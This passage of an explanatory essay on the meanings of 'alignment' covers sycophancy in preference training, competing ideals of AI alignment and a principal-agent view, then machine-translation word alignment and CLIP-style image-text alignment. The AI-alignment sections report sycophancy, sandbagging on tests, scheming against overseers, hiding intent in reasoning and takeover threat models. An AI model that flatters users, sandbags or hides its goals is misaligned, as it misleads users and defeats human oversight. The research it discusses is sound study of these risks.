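p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

If p is 0.3, m₁ is 2 and m₀ is 1, the change is 0.21 / 1.3, or about 0.16, so the trained model agrees 46% of the time instead of 30%. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, the same training reduces flattery. When p is close to zero, because the model almost always gives the right answer whatever the user believes, training has little effect whichever of m₁ and m₀ is larger. In a related test, Shapira and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more samples increased flattery on questions where the reward favoured agreement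 and reduced it on the others.

Answers that agree with the user can win most comparisons with a correction yet earn a lower average reward. Suppose judges compare each of ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They prefer nine of the ten by 60 to 40, but reject the last, which endorses something dangerous, by 99 to 1. The agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons, yet by the Bradley–Terry formula their average reward is about 0.1 lower than the correction's. Even two researchers who define alignment as preference fitting could therefore disagree about flattery if one used win rates and the other used average rewards.

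Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is "a feature of the preference distribution" and not a failure of reward modelling. They would call it a failure of specification if a mathematical proof checker gave extra points for agreeing with the user. But if people like agreement, a reward model that favours it has learned their preferences correctly.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty produces the model closest to the ordinary RLHF solution among those that flatter no more than the reference model. They accept a somewhat worse fit to preferences in exchange for accuracy. They have not yet tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of preference training.

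### Three ideals

Jha and colleagues argue that conflicts of this kind occur across the main uses of "AI alignment". They sort those uses into three ideals, shown in the table.

| Ideal | What researchers want to align (x) | With what (y) | Source of the feared harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Measurable behaviour on particular tasks | Developers' intentions | None in particular |
| Social Judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | An external moral or social standard | Incompetence or misdirected competence |
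| Takeover Avoidance | The goals of future, highly capable systems | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | Misdirected competence |

The InstructGPT paper is classed under Task Reliability. A video site's recommender system shows how Task Reliability differs from Social Judiciousness. The system is reliable if it gets the clicks its developers want, but it is misaligned with society if it leaves viewers addicted or polarised. Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. People who hold this ideal worry that a very capable system with such a goal would have a reason to hide the goal until nobody could interfere.

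Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals compete because they address different threats. Some social harms occur because a system is bad at its job, as when face recognition misidentifies people with darker skin. A takeover, however, would require an extremely capable system. Making systems more competent can therefore reduce one danger while increasing the other.

The main example is hallucination, a model's tendency to present false statements as fact. Someone concerned with misinformation would welcome a method that reduces it, but someone concerned with AI takeover might object. A better-informed model may also know more about its own situation, including when developers are testing it. It could then be better at scheming against its overseers or at sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

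This example depends on how the developer reduces hallucination. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" can reduce false statements and need not give it any new knowledge about the world, but better access to facts can add to the knowledge it has available. Takeover Avoidance therefore conflicts only with certain ways of reducing hallucination, and Jha and colleagues do not show how common those are.

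They raise a similar problem with fixing the flattering model. A model may need better access to the truth to push back on a user's mistakes, and that access could again increase its awareness of its situation. It may also have to refuse some requests, such as help with a pseudoscientific theory. People who fear that AI will gradually deprive humanity of influence might dislike giving companies and their models the power to overrule users. But a "non-judgmental" model that never pushes back could be socially harmful too.

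### Positive and negative alignment

Jha and colleagues find another source of conflict in how researchers evaluate a system. *Positive alignment* prescribes the properties people want it to have, and *negative alignment* the properties they don't want. Logically, these can come to the same thing. Let D(a) mean that the system does a, and W(a) that its developers want it to do a. The two requirements are then

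for every act a: if D(a), then W(a)

for every act a: if not W(a), then not D(a)

Each statement is the contrapositive of the other, so they are equivalent, but in practice researchers check them on different sets of acts. They can give a model a mathematics test to see whether it does what they want, but to check that it avoids everything they don't want, they would have to look for failures of every kind, most of which nobody has listed.

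A model can therefore improve on the test while getting worse elsewhere. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 2025 reasoning models that hallucinated more than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a set of questions about people. Jha and colleagues connect Task Reliability with positive alignment and the other two ideals with negative alignment.

In their more worrying example, developers train a model to write only inoffensive reasoning before its answer. This may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent. The danger of a takeover would then grow, but someone who examined only the text would call the training a success because the text had improved.

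### Objections and replies

Jha and colleagues reject the objection that people who disagree about alignment differ only in their values. They argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another ideal must find a takeover implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. They also reject the objection that one broad concept covers everyone's concerns, because no single ideal can unify aims if some interventions advance one aim and set back another. They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which cannot both be true of the same thing.

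The first reply is hasty, since a researcher could think a takeover quite possible and still prefer to work on harms that are already happening. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that "alignment" has several meanings, because two people who agree that a takeover would be a failure of alignment and disagree only about how likely it is could be using the same concept.

A more modest objection is that the ideals conflict occasionally but mostly support each other. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several of them, such as filtering harmful material from training data or having outsiders evaluate models. But they note that "evaluation" covers many different tests, so a regulator worried about discrimination might end up with an audit of whether a model can copy itself to other computers. They also report finding no argument in the published literature that the ideals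 broadly agree.

The regulator's mistake is a good reason to define terms, but it doesn't show that the ideals conflict, because an auditor with enough time could run both tests. Anyone who calls the ideals "mostly complementary" or "often competing" needs evidence, but nobody seems to have counted how often work on one ideal helps or harms another, so both claims are guesses.

The third objection is that the argument needs data, such as surveys, interviews or analyses of citations. Jha and colleagues answer that researchers must first know what they are counting. They discuss a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own community. This pattern is evidence of two groups, but it can't show that their aims conflict.

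They propose future research on how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase abilities relevant to scheming, and on whether models with greater awareness of their situation are better at sandbagging on safety tests. They report no measurements for either question. Their reply justifies drawing the distinctions first. But they also claim that realistic interventions can help one ideal and harm another, and only experiments can show how often or how badly that happens.

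### Do trade-offs prove separate concepts?

One concept can include conflicting aims. Many researchers define an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless, yet *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports a trade-off between truthfulness and training a model to refuse harmful requests. To reduce this trade-off, the paper separates the internal features involved in refusal from those involved in hallucination, and preserves the refusal features during further training. It reports that this kept the model safe without increasing hallucination. If so, at least some conflicts between the aims of alignment are practical problems that better engineering can remove, unlike the logical conflict between "red all over" and "green all over".

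Separate concepts also need not conflict. Word alignment in translation differs from alignment with human values, but a better method for linking French and English words doesn't make a chat model less honest. Whether two goals conflict is therefore a poor test of whether a word has more than one meaning.

A simpler account is that AI researchers use one relation, "x is aligned with y", and fill in different values for x and y. The word "fits" works the same way. A coat taken in to fit one brother may no longer fit the other, but "fits" means the same thing for both. On this view, most of the rival definitions of AI alignment are different choices of x and y, and people argue because they leave those choices unstated.

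Most of what Jha and colleagues say still holds after this change. A single modification can still make a model more aligned for one choice of x and y and less aligned for another, so an unqualified claim that it "improves alignment" remains misleading. They are also right that the ideals differ in more than whose wishes count. One concerns outputs that a researcher can score today, and another concerns the goals of systems that do not yet exist, so evidence about the first may have very little bearing on the second.

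### Aligned for whom?

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats value alignment as a class of problems that vary with whose objectives count. He borrows the economic theory of principals and agents, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may not act in her interest. For example, an estate agent may prefer a quick sale to the best price. LaCroix says the problem can arise with an AI agent if its objective differs from the principal's true objective, or if one side has information that the other lacks.

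He describes three axes along which misalignment can vary. The *objectives* axis concerns how well the system's formal goal captures what its principal wants, and corresponds roughly to outer alignment. The *information* axis concerns what people can observe and verify about the system, and he relates it to inner alignment. The *principals* axis concerns whose goals count, including those of people the system affects who had no part in making or buying it.

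Predictive policing involves all three. A police force wants less crime, but the system predicts crime from past arrests, which partly reflect where officers were already patrolling. If the force sends more officers to the same streets, they make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. Residents usually cannot inspect or correct the system. The company that sells it could be satisfied with it even if it fails the people it affects most.

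LaCroix concludes that it is incoherent to ask whether a sufficiently complex system is aligned without qualification. He would ask whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". In the wedding case, the flattering answer suits the woman's wish for comfort and perhaps the company's wish for returning customers, but not her sister's interest in an apology. It may not suit the woman a month later. Once somebody specifies the principal, these verdicts no longer contradict each other. The interests still conflict, because the developer has to choose one way for the model to answer.

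The information axis fits less well. Lack of information prevents people from knowing whether a system is aligned and from correcting it if it isn't, but it doesn't make the system misaligned, just as an honest accountant is still honest if her client never checks the books. LaCroix, however, writes that a system with a perfectly specified objective can fail to be aligned because nobody can monitor or verify its outputs. He also says that artificial agents have no values of their own because people program their objectives, but the CoinRun agent learned a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

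LaCroix suggests that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has a narrow goal and few people with a direct stake in how it works. He offers this as a structural claim, not a theorem. The claim is plausible, but it assumes that developers' methods won't improve quickly enough to compensate.

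He goes further and claims that, for sufficiently complex objectives, it is impossible in principle to measure degrees of misalignment. If researchers could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the true objective, he argues, they could use that measure to design a better proxy. But a measure can be informative and still be too slow or expensive for training. Developers could follow up a sample of users for a month, for example, but not every user after every answer. Cheng and colleagues measured part of such a gap when they found that answers with higher ratings made people less willing to repair a relationship. Their result is evidence that ratings can miss something important, though it doesn't settle what the true objective is.

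### Naming the object, the target and the proxy

Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers identify what they are trying to align and the target they use, and distinguish the high-level ideal from the proxy they study. For the flattering model, the object could be the model with its standard prompt, the target could be advice that users would still endorse a month later, and the proxy could be paid judges' choices between two answers. The developer could then report that the new model won 60% of comparisons without claiming that its advice had improved, and readers would know to ask for a test of whether users still endorsed the advice after a month.

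They also suggest qualified terms such as "Preference Alignment", which they use for a system that has something like its own preferences, and whose preferences are desirable by some standard. Xiao and Zhu's textbook uses almost the same phrase, "human preference alignment", for training a model on people's choices. A qualified term can therefore be as ambiguous as the original if authors mean different things by it, and a sentence that specifies the object, target and proxy is safer than a new label.

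The same precision would help people who write rules for AI. Jha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and calls for evaluation with appropriate technical tools, but does not distinguish between ideals of alignment. An auditor looking for demographic bias needs different methods from one testing whether a system can copy itself without permission. If a rule required an "alignment audit" without specifying the object and the target, the auditor, or the company paying for the audit, would choose which kind to carry out.

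## Word alignment in machine translation

"Alignment" was an ordinary technical term in machine translation by the early 1990s, about twenty years before MIRI's drafts mentioned "aligned AI". Researchers used it in the correspondence sense, for the links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation.

Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define it formally. If the source sentence has J words and the translation has I words, an alignment A is any subset of the possible pairs of positions:

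A ⊆ {(j, i): j = 1, …, J; i = 1, …, I}

Links can therefore cross, and a word can have several links or none. In Koehn's (2023) lecture slides *IBM Model 1 and the EM Algorithm*, the German word "klitzeklein" links to two English words, "very small". If a translator translates "das Haus ist klein" as "the house is just small", the word "just" links to no German word.

Other cases are harder to decide. When aligning "John does not live here" with "John wohnt hier nicht", "does" could be linked to the verb "wohnt", to the negation "nicht" or to neither. The German idiom "biss ins Gras" (literally "bit into the grass") means "kicked the bucket", but "Gras" does not mean "bucket" in other contexts. Och and Ney concede that correspondence between words "is subjective".

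"Alignment" has similar meanings in other sciences. Biologists align DNA or protein sequences by matching their corresponding positions, and speech researchers use "forced alignment" to match the words of a transcript to times in a recording.

### Sentence alignment

Before linking words, researchers need to know which sentences are translations of each other. Translators sometimes split a long sentence in two or merge two short ones, so matching sentences by position soon goes wrong. In 1993 William Gale and Kenneth Church of AT&T Bell Laboratories published a method that uses sentence length to find the matches, since long sentences tend to have long translations.

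Suppose an English paragraph has sentences of 40 and 95 characters, and its French version has sentences of 44, 50 and 52. The method would probably pair the first English sentence with the first French one, and the second with the other two, which total 102 characters. To choose the pairings for a whole text, it uses dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of choices without trying them all. It needs no dictionary, but it assumes that the translator kept the content in roughly the same order.

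### IBM Model 1

Also in 1993, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM published five statistical models of translation, numbered in order of complexity. The researchers faced what Koehn calls a chicken-and-egg problem. If they had had a large collection of translated sentences with the links between words marked, they could have estimated translation probabilities by counting how often "Haus" corresponds to "house". They had no such collection, nor did they have the translation probabilities from which they could have worked out the likely links.

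Model 1 describes how a German sentence f could give rise to an English sentence e. Each English word comes from one German word, or from an imaginary extra word called NULL, which accounts for additions like "just". The probability of the English sentence together with a particular alignment a is

p(e, a | f) = ε / (m + 1)ⁿ × t(e₁ | f_a(1)) × t(e₂ | f_a(2)) × … × t(eₙ | f_a(n))

Here m is the number of German words and n the number of English words. The English word at position j comes from the German word at position a(j), and t(e | f) is the probability that the German word f translates as the English word e. The constant ε concerns the length of the sentence. Each of the n English words has m + 1 possible origins, so there are (m + 1)ⁿ possible alignments, which the model treats as equally likely beforehand.

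For "das Haus ist klein" and "the house is small", Koehn uses translation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplying their product, about 0.18, by ε/5⁴ gives 0.00029ε. Word order doesn't affect this calculation, so "small is house the" would be just as probable with the links rearranged. Model 1 is a poor account of how sentences work, but it can still be used to learn which words translate which.

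The method for finding this out is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the links and estimating the translation probabilities. In the expectation step, each English word has one unit of credit, which the algorithm divides among the German words in the same sentence pair:

credit(e, f) = t(e | f) / (sum of t(e | f′) over all the German words f′ in the sentence)

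In the maximization step, the algorithm adds up the credit that each pair of words received in the whole collection. It then divides by the German word's total:

new t(e | f) = (total credit for e and f) / (total credit for f with all English words)

The two steps repeat until the probabilities stop changing.

### A worked example

Three sentence pairs can show how this works: "das Haus / the house", "das Buch / the book" and "ein Buch / a book". The example omits the NULL word to keep the arithmetic short. The pairs contain four distinct English words, so each starts with a probability of 0.25 as the translation of any German word.

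In the first round, every English word has two equally likely candidates, and each candidate gets half a unit. "Das" occurs in two pairs, so it receives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 unit from "the", 0.5 from "house" and 0.5 from "book", for a total of 2. The new probability of "the" given "das" is 1/2 = 0.50, while "house" and "book" each have 0.25. At this stage the algorithm has only counted how often words occur together, as the teaching note *Model 1 EM example* points out.

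In the second round, the candidates are no longer equal. In "das Buch / the book", the probability of "the" is 0.50 given "das" but only 0.25 given "Buch", so "das" gets 0.50 / 0.75 = 2/3 of the credit for "the". By the same reasoning, "Buch" gets 2/3 of the credit for "book" and "das" only 1/3. In "das Haus / the house", "das" and "Haus" still share "the" equally, but "das" gets only 1/3 of the credit for "house". The new probability is therefore

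t(the | das) = (1/2 + 2/3) / (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 7/11 ≈ 0.64

The probability rises for two reasons. "Das" receives more credit for "the", because "Buch" is now a less likely source of that word. It also receives less credit for "house" and "book", because "Haus" and "Buch" are now more likely sources of those words. The table gives the figures from Koehn's slides, rounded to two decimal places.

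| Probability | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" given "das" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "house" given "das" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0 |
| "the" given "Haus" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0 |
| "house" given "Haus" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1 |

The last two rows are more surprising because "Haus" occurs only once, next to both "the" and "house", so counting alone could not separate the two. The sentence about the book provides the evidence by connecting "the" with "das", which leaves "house" for "Haus". If a collection contained only "das Haus / the house", all the probabilities would stay equal however long the algorithm ran. For the same reason, Model 1 could not match the individual words in "guten Morgen / good morning" if the two German words never occurred apart.

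Under Model 1, two 20-word sentences have 21²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁶, possible alignments. But each English word's link is independent of the others, so the algorithm can treat the words one at a time and needs only 21 × 20 = 420 translation probabilities.

IBM Model 2 extends Model 1 by accounting for the positions of words. Model 3 adds "fertility", the number of words that a word tends to produce, as when the German "übermorgen" becomes "the day after tomorrow". Model 4 accounts for how far words move relative to their neighbours, and Model 5 corrects a flaw in how Models 3 and 4 assign probabilities. Koehn notes that only Model 1 has a global maximum, so researchers use its results as a starting point for the others.

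### Alignment error rate

To evaluate an aligner, researchers compare its links with links that people have marked by hand. Och and Ney asked their annotators to mark two kinds. *Sure* links (S) are for unambiguous cases, and *possible* links (P) are for ambiguous ones, especially in idioms and free translations or where a function word is missing. Every sure link also counts as possible. If A is the set of links that the aligner proposes, the alignment error rate (AER) is

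AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

The bars mean "the number of links in", and A ∩ S is the set of links in both A and S. An aligner errs when it misses a sure link or proposes a link that is neither sure nor possible.

Take "John does not live here" and "John wohnt hier nicht" again. Suppose the annotators mark four sure links: John–John, live–wohnt, here–hier and not–nicht. They also mark does–wohnt and does–nicht as possible. An aligner proposes John–John, live–wohnt, here–hier, does–nicht and not–hier. Three of its five links are sure and four are at least possible, so

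AER = 1 − (3 + 4) / (5 + 4) = 2/9 ≈ 0.22

If the aligner had linked "not" to "nicht" instead of "hier", its error rate would have been zero, even if it had also left "does" unlinked.

Typically, two people annotated each sentence, then could revise their work after seeing where they differed. Och and Ney counted a link as sure only if both annotators had marked it sure, and as possible if either had marked it at all. Each annotator's own sure links therefore have an error rate of zero against the combined reference. When the annotators disagree about a link, an aligner can match either of them without penalty. A reward model lacks this flexibility because it must give each answer a single score.

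Annotating word alignments requires human judgement, as annotating preference data does, but the annotator judges which words correspond rather than which answer is better. This judgement doesn't depend on how anyone wants a system to behave. An aligner succeeds if it finds the corresponding words in the translation, even if the sentence is a threat or a lie.

The purpose of an alignment affects which mistakes matter most. The standard models allow each word on one side only one link, which causes trouble with compounds like "Zahnarzttermin" ("dentist's appointment"), so Och and Ney ran their models in both directions and combined the results. They measured *precision*, the share of proposed links that are at least possible, and *recall*, the share of sure links that the aligner finds. On debates from the Canadian parliament, keeping only the links that both runs found gave a precision of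 96.8% and a recall of 92.3%, while keeping every link from either run gave 84.2% and 97.6%. Och and Ney suggest that someone compiling a dictionary might want the first set, and someone building a translation system the second.

Better models had much lower error rates on the same debates. With 1.47 million sentence pairs, a simple measure of how often words occur together had an error rate of 38.9%, Model 1 had 25.9%, and Och and Ney's own Model 6, which combines Model 4 with another kind of model, had 8.7%.

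EM makes the recorded translations as probable as possible rather than minimising this error rate, and it uses no hand-marked links. Och and Ney acknowledge that this objective "is not necessarily directly related to alignment quality". The two usually improved together, but in one test on German and English, a model's error rate was lowest after two rounds of training and then rose significantly, because the model had begun to fit chance patterns in the training text. A training objective can therefore differ from what its designers want even in systems that do not deal with human values.

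### From word alignment to attention

Statistical translation systems used word alignments to build their tables of phrases and translations. Neural networks made this step unnecessary, as Li (2022) explains in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*. In an early neural system, an encoder network turned the source sentence into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder network produced the translation from that vector. Long sentences were a problem because a fifty-word sentence had to fit into a vector of the same length as a five-word sentence.

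Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio proposed a solution in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their encoder keeps a separate vector hⱼ for each source word. Before the decoder writes word number t of the translation, the network calculates a score s(t, j) for each source word j and converts the scores into weights:

α(t, j) = exp(s(t, j)) / (sum of exp(s(t, k)) over all source words k)

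The decoder then receives a weighted average of the source vectors:

c(t) = α(t, 1) · h₁ + α(t, 2) · h₂ + … + α(t, m) · hₘ

Suppose the network is translating "das Haus", has produced "the", and now gives "das" a score of 0 and "Haus" a score of 2. The weights are then 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 and e² / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.88, so the average consists mostly of the vector for "Haus", which should help the decoder write "house". The network learns to calculate these scores as it learns to translate, without labels showing which words correspond.

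Researchers now call this mechanism attention. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio described the weights as "soft alignments", because a weight can be anything from 0 to 1, whereas a word alignment either contains a link or doesn't. According to Li, their paper mentions "attention" only three times and "alignment" more than twenty.

Attention weights resemble the credit in Model 1 in that both add up to 1 for each word of the translation. But the credit is the probability that a particular source word produced the translated word, while an attention weight is only one vector's share of an average. The decoder can use that average for anything that improves its predictions, including grammar and punctuation.

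The transformer design of current language models also applies attention within a single text, relating each word to others around it. Most chat models therefore use a descendant of word alignment, whether or not they are aligned with human values.

### Are attention weights good alignments?

The first examples were encouraging but mixed. In a diagram from Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, the weights connected "the man" with "l'homme" as a whole. They considered this better than linking "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme" separately, because a translator has to know the noun to choose the French article. But Li finds that in the same diagram the weights connect "said" almost equally with its translation, "dit", and with a full stop.

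Li reports a more systematic test of the idea from 2017, in which Ghader and Monz compared attention weights with hand-marked links. The match was close for nouns and much looser for verbs, yet the network translated verbs more accurately on average. If good translation depended on attending to the aligned word, the network should have translated verbs less accurately. A network choosing a verb seems to draw on other parts of the sentence as well, perhaps the subject or an indication of time.

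In a 2021 study of a transformer, Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found that attention only sometimes agrees with word alignments, though it largely explains what the network predicts. Many of the wrong links went to the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence marker. This tended to happen when the prediction depended little on the source, for example halfway through "ladies and gentlemen". They conjecture that the network had learned to put its attention on these tokens when it didn't need the source words.

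Error rates also depend on how researchers extract links from the weights. The table gives some results that Li collected for one German–English test set. GIZA++ is Och and Ney's statistical aligner.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Average of the attention weights in one layer of a transformer (2019) | 32.6% |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà's method (2021) | 22.1% |
| GIZA++ | 18.7% |
| Attention weights from a different step (2020) | 17.9% |

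The method in the last row reads the attention weights when the decoder takes in a translated word, rather than when it is about to write that word. With this change, attention weights finally did slightly better than GIZA++, a program based on models from the 1990s and early 2000s. The network evidently already contained the alignment information, but researchers had first looked for it at a different step.

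Li concludes that attention models alignments "implicitly but imperfectly" and does not replace word alignment as a task. This is right if attention is judged by how well it matches the annotators' links. But a large weight on a full stop might not be an error if the weights are judged by how well they show what the network relied on. Researchers can't easily settle the question by collecting better annotations because, as Li notes, people can't sensibly assign exact fractions to pairs of words.

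### Word alignment in 2025 and 2026

Translation systems no longer need word alignments, but researchers still use them for other tasks, such as label projection. For example, a researcher may want to mark the names of people and places in a language that has few tools for doing so. She can translate the text into English, run English software that labels the names, and use the alignment to copy each label back to the original words. Alignments can also reveal omissions. If a leaflet reads "do not take with alcohol" and "not" isn't linked to any word in the translation, the translation may have lost the warning. If it has, the aligner was correct to leave "not" unlinked, even though the translation is seriously wrong.

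*Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) also mentions detecting hallucinations and training multilingual models. *OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds translation memories (databases of earlier translations that professional translators consult) and the transfer of formatting codes from a document to its translation.

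Most recent aligners take the vectors that a multilingual language model calculates for each word or part of a word, and compare every source vector with every target vector. SimAlign, a method from 2020, links two words if each is the other's closest match. It requires no further training, whereas Och and Ney's models had to be trained on translated sentences in the two languages.

Translation models, whose predecessors were built using word alignment, can also be used to align words. *TransAlign* (2025) does this for label projection with the encoder of NLLB, a translation model that covers about 200 languages. It led to an average score of 80.0 on two sets of labelling tasks, compared with 78.7 for an earlier aligner, in languages that both aligners' underlying models had seen in training. A version of NLLB with more than five times as many parameters did no better.

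Large language models can also supply training data. Yang and colleagues used one to translate web texts, producing about 9 million pairs, and trained a much smaller model of 0.3 billion parameters on these pairs. They then refined the smaller model with links marked by people, and it aligns both words and sentences. Researchers in the 1990s had to depend on texts that people had already translated, such as parliamentary debates.

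Asking a language model for the links directly has worked less well. Wastl and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, a simple prompt with one example and asked it to list the links between two texts. On single sentences, its error rate was about 18% for Latin–Greek and for English–French, but 63% for English–Japanese. On whole documents, it was between 93% and nearly 100% for all six language pairs. These results don't show what larger models could do. Wastl and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which language models became competitive at aligning sentences after training on hand-marked links.

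Documents are difficult for the older methods too, because a name, a comma or the word "and" can occur hundreds of times in a long text, and each occurrence resembles all the others. Wastl and colleagues first divide the table of similarities into four large blocks and discard those where the two texts have little in common. They then halve the size of the blocks and repeat until they reach single words. Averaged over three models, this reduced the error rate on documents from 41.2% to 32.6%. A simpler method favours words at the same relative position in both texts. For English and Japanese, it did worse than no constraint with one of the models, because the relative positions of matching words differed too much.

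No one had marked word links across whole documents, so Wastl and colleagues assembled their test documents from sentence pairs that annotators had aligned separately. If a translator moved a phrase into the next sentence, the reference would contain no link for it, and an aligner that correctly linked the phrase would be marked wrong.

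## Image-text and representation alignment

Researchers working with pictures, sound and video took the idea of alignment partly from machine translation. In translation, alignment links words across two languages, while cross-modal alignment matches items from different kinds of data, or *modalities*, such as a photograph and its caption. The term covers at least four tasks: linking parts of an image to words, placing whole images and texts in one vector space, connecting an image network to a language model, and making a generated picture fit its prompt. "Representational alignment" is a broader term for similarity between the internal states of two systems, which may be networks, animals or people.

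### Linking parts of an image to words

*Multimodal Machine Learning*, a survey by Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017), lists alignment as one of five core challenges in the field, alongside representation, translation, fusion and co-learning. It defines alignment as working out how the parts of an item in one modality relate to the parts of an item in another. For a captioned photograph, this means matching regions of the picture to words or phrases in the caption.

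Alignment is *explicit* if the researcher's goal is to find the links themselves, such as those between the steps of a recipe and moments in a cooking video. It is *implicit* if a system works out the links as part of doing another task. For example, a captioning network with attention gives weights to areas of the photograph as it writes each word, but its users see only the caption. Researchers can score explicit alignment against links that people have marked by hand. They usually don't score implicit alignment separately, so a network can score well for a good caption even if it gave most weight to the wrong part of the photograph.

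Many explicit methods for sequences use dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to fit another and finds the best fit by dynamic programming, the technique Gale and Church used to align sentences. The method requires a measure of similarity between the elements, and there is no obvious one for a film scene and a sentence. To align television episodes with plot summaries, one team measured similarity by whether the same characters appeared in the scene and the sentence.

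In *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2014), Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li trained a network to learn the similarities between regions of a picture and words in its caption. They started from the observation that captions often refer to a particular place in the picture without saying where it is. Their model turns each region and each word into a vector in a common space and measures similarity by the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. As Baltrušaitis and colleagues explain, the model learns these similarities indirectly, by learning to retrieve the right caption for a picture, so nobody has to mark which word belongs to which region.

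*DeepDiary* (2016), which applies the method to photographs of people's daily lives, matches each region with its most similar word and adds up these best scores. If a photograph has two regions, a dog and a frisbee, and the caption is "dog catches frisbee", the dog's region might score highest with "dog" (2.1) and the frisbee's with "frisbee" (1.8), for a total of 3.9. A caption about a woman reading a newspaper might get 0.7. Training widens such gaps, and the links between regions and words emerge as a by-product, much as IBM Model 1 learned word links from whole sentences. This version has a weakness, because it links every region to a word. If the software also detects a patch of sky, it will link the sky to something in the caption, whereas Model 1 had a NULL word for such cases.

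*Attend to what I say* (K M and Jawahar, 2026) links the speech in conference talks to regions of the speakers' slides, so that software can highlight the relevant part. The paper tests several methods on 150 slides from 14 talks. Its correctness score falls when a method picks wrong regions, and its missing score is the share of relevant regions the method overlooks. A method that never picks anything gets a perfect correctness score but does badly on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A method that compares sentence vectors got the best F1 score, because the larger language models sometimes misread generic phrases and picked regions for them.

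K M and Jawahar also had a language model correct the speech transcripts using the text on the slides. The model repaired some names, but the word error rate rose from about 3% to 8%. In one transcript it changed the number of models from "91.000", which the speaker had said, to "91.125", presumably the number on the slide. An aligner should link the speech and the slide without altering either, but this correction made the transcript less accurate by changing it to agree with the slide.

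### A shared space for images and texts

In 2021 OpenAI researchers presented CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same size. CLIP scales all the vectors to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here x is the vector of an image and y the vector of its text.

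*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes CLIP as a model that explicitly aims to align images with text. Baltrušaitis and colleagues had classified shared spaces like CLIP's as "coordinated" representations rather than as alignment, because their definition of alignment covers only links between the parts of items. Their chapter on alignment therefore omits many of CLIP's forerunners.

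CLIP trains on a batch of N pairs at a time. Let uᵢ be the vector of image i and vⱼ the vector of text j. The contrastive loss for image i is

−ln( exp(uᵢ · vᵢ / T) / [exp(uᵢ · v₁ / T) + … + exp(uᵢ · v_N / T)] )

The fraction is the probability that the model picks the right text for the image out of all N texts. T is a positive number called the temperature, and lowering it makes the probabilities more sensitive to small differences in similarity. The loss for each text has the same form with images and texts swapped, and the total loss is the average over all images and texts.

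A batch of two pairs is enough to show the calculation. The table gives the dot products.

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a cat on a sofa" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the dog | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Photograph of the cat | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With T = 0.1, the model gives the right text for the dog's photograph a probability of e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶) ≈ 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. The cat's photograph gives the same result because its two similarities also differ by 0.2. When captions are matched to photographs, the probability of the right match is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵) ≈ 0.95 for the dog's caption, a loss of 0.05, and e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁶) ≈ 0.73 for the cat's caption, a loss of 0.31. The average of the four losses is about 0.15. The cat's caption contributes most because it is almost as similar to the wrong photograph as to the right one, so training will mainly act to widen that gap.

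Only the differences between similarities affect this loss. If every number in the table fell by 0.3, the loss would still be 0.15, although each photograph would be much further from its own caption. Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed a measure in 2020 that does register the change. They define alignment as the expected distance between matched pairs, usually squared:

alignment = average of ‖f(a) − f(b)‖² over matched pairs (a, b)

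Here f(a) and f(b) are the vectors of the two items, and a lower number means better alignment. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the dot product. The photographs in the table are at squared distances of 0.4 and 0.6 from their captions, an average of 0.5. After the fall of 0.3, the average would be 1.1. Something like this happens in practice. Liang and colleagues reported in 2022 that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space.

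A model could get a perfect alignment of 0 by giving every image and every text the same vector, which would make it useless. Wang and Isola therefore pair alignment with a second measure:

uniformity = ln( average of exp(−2‖f(a) − f(b)‖²) over random pairs (a, b) )

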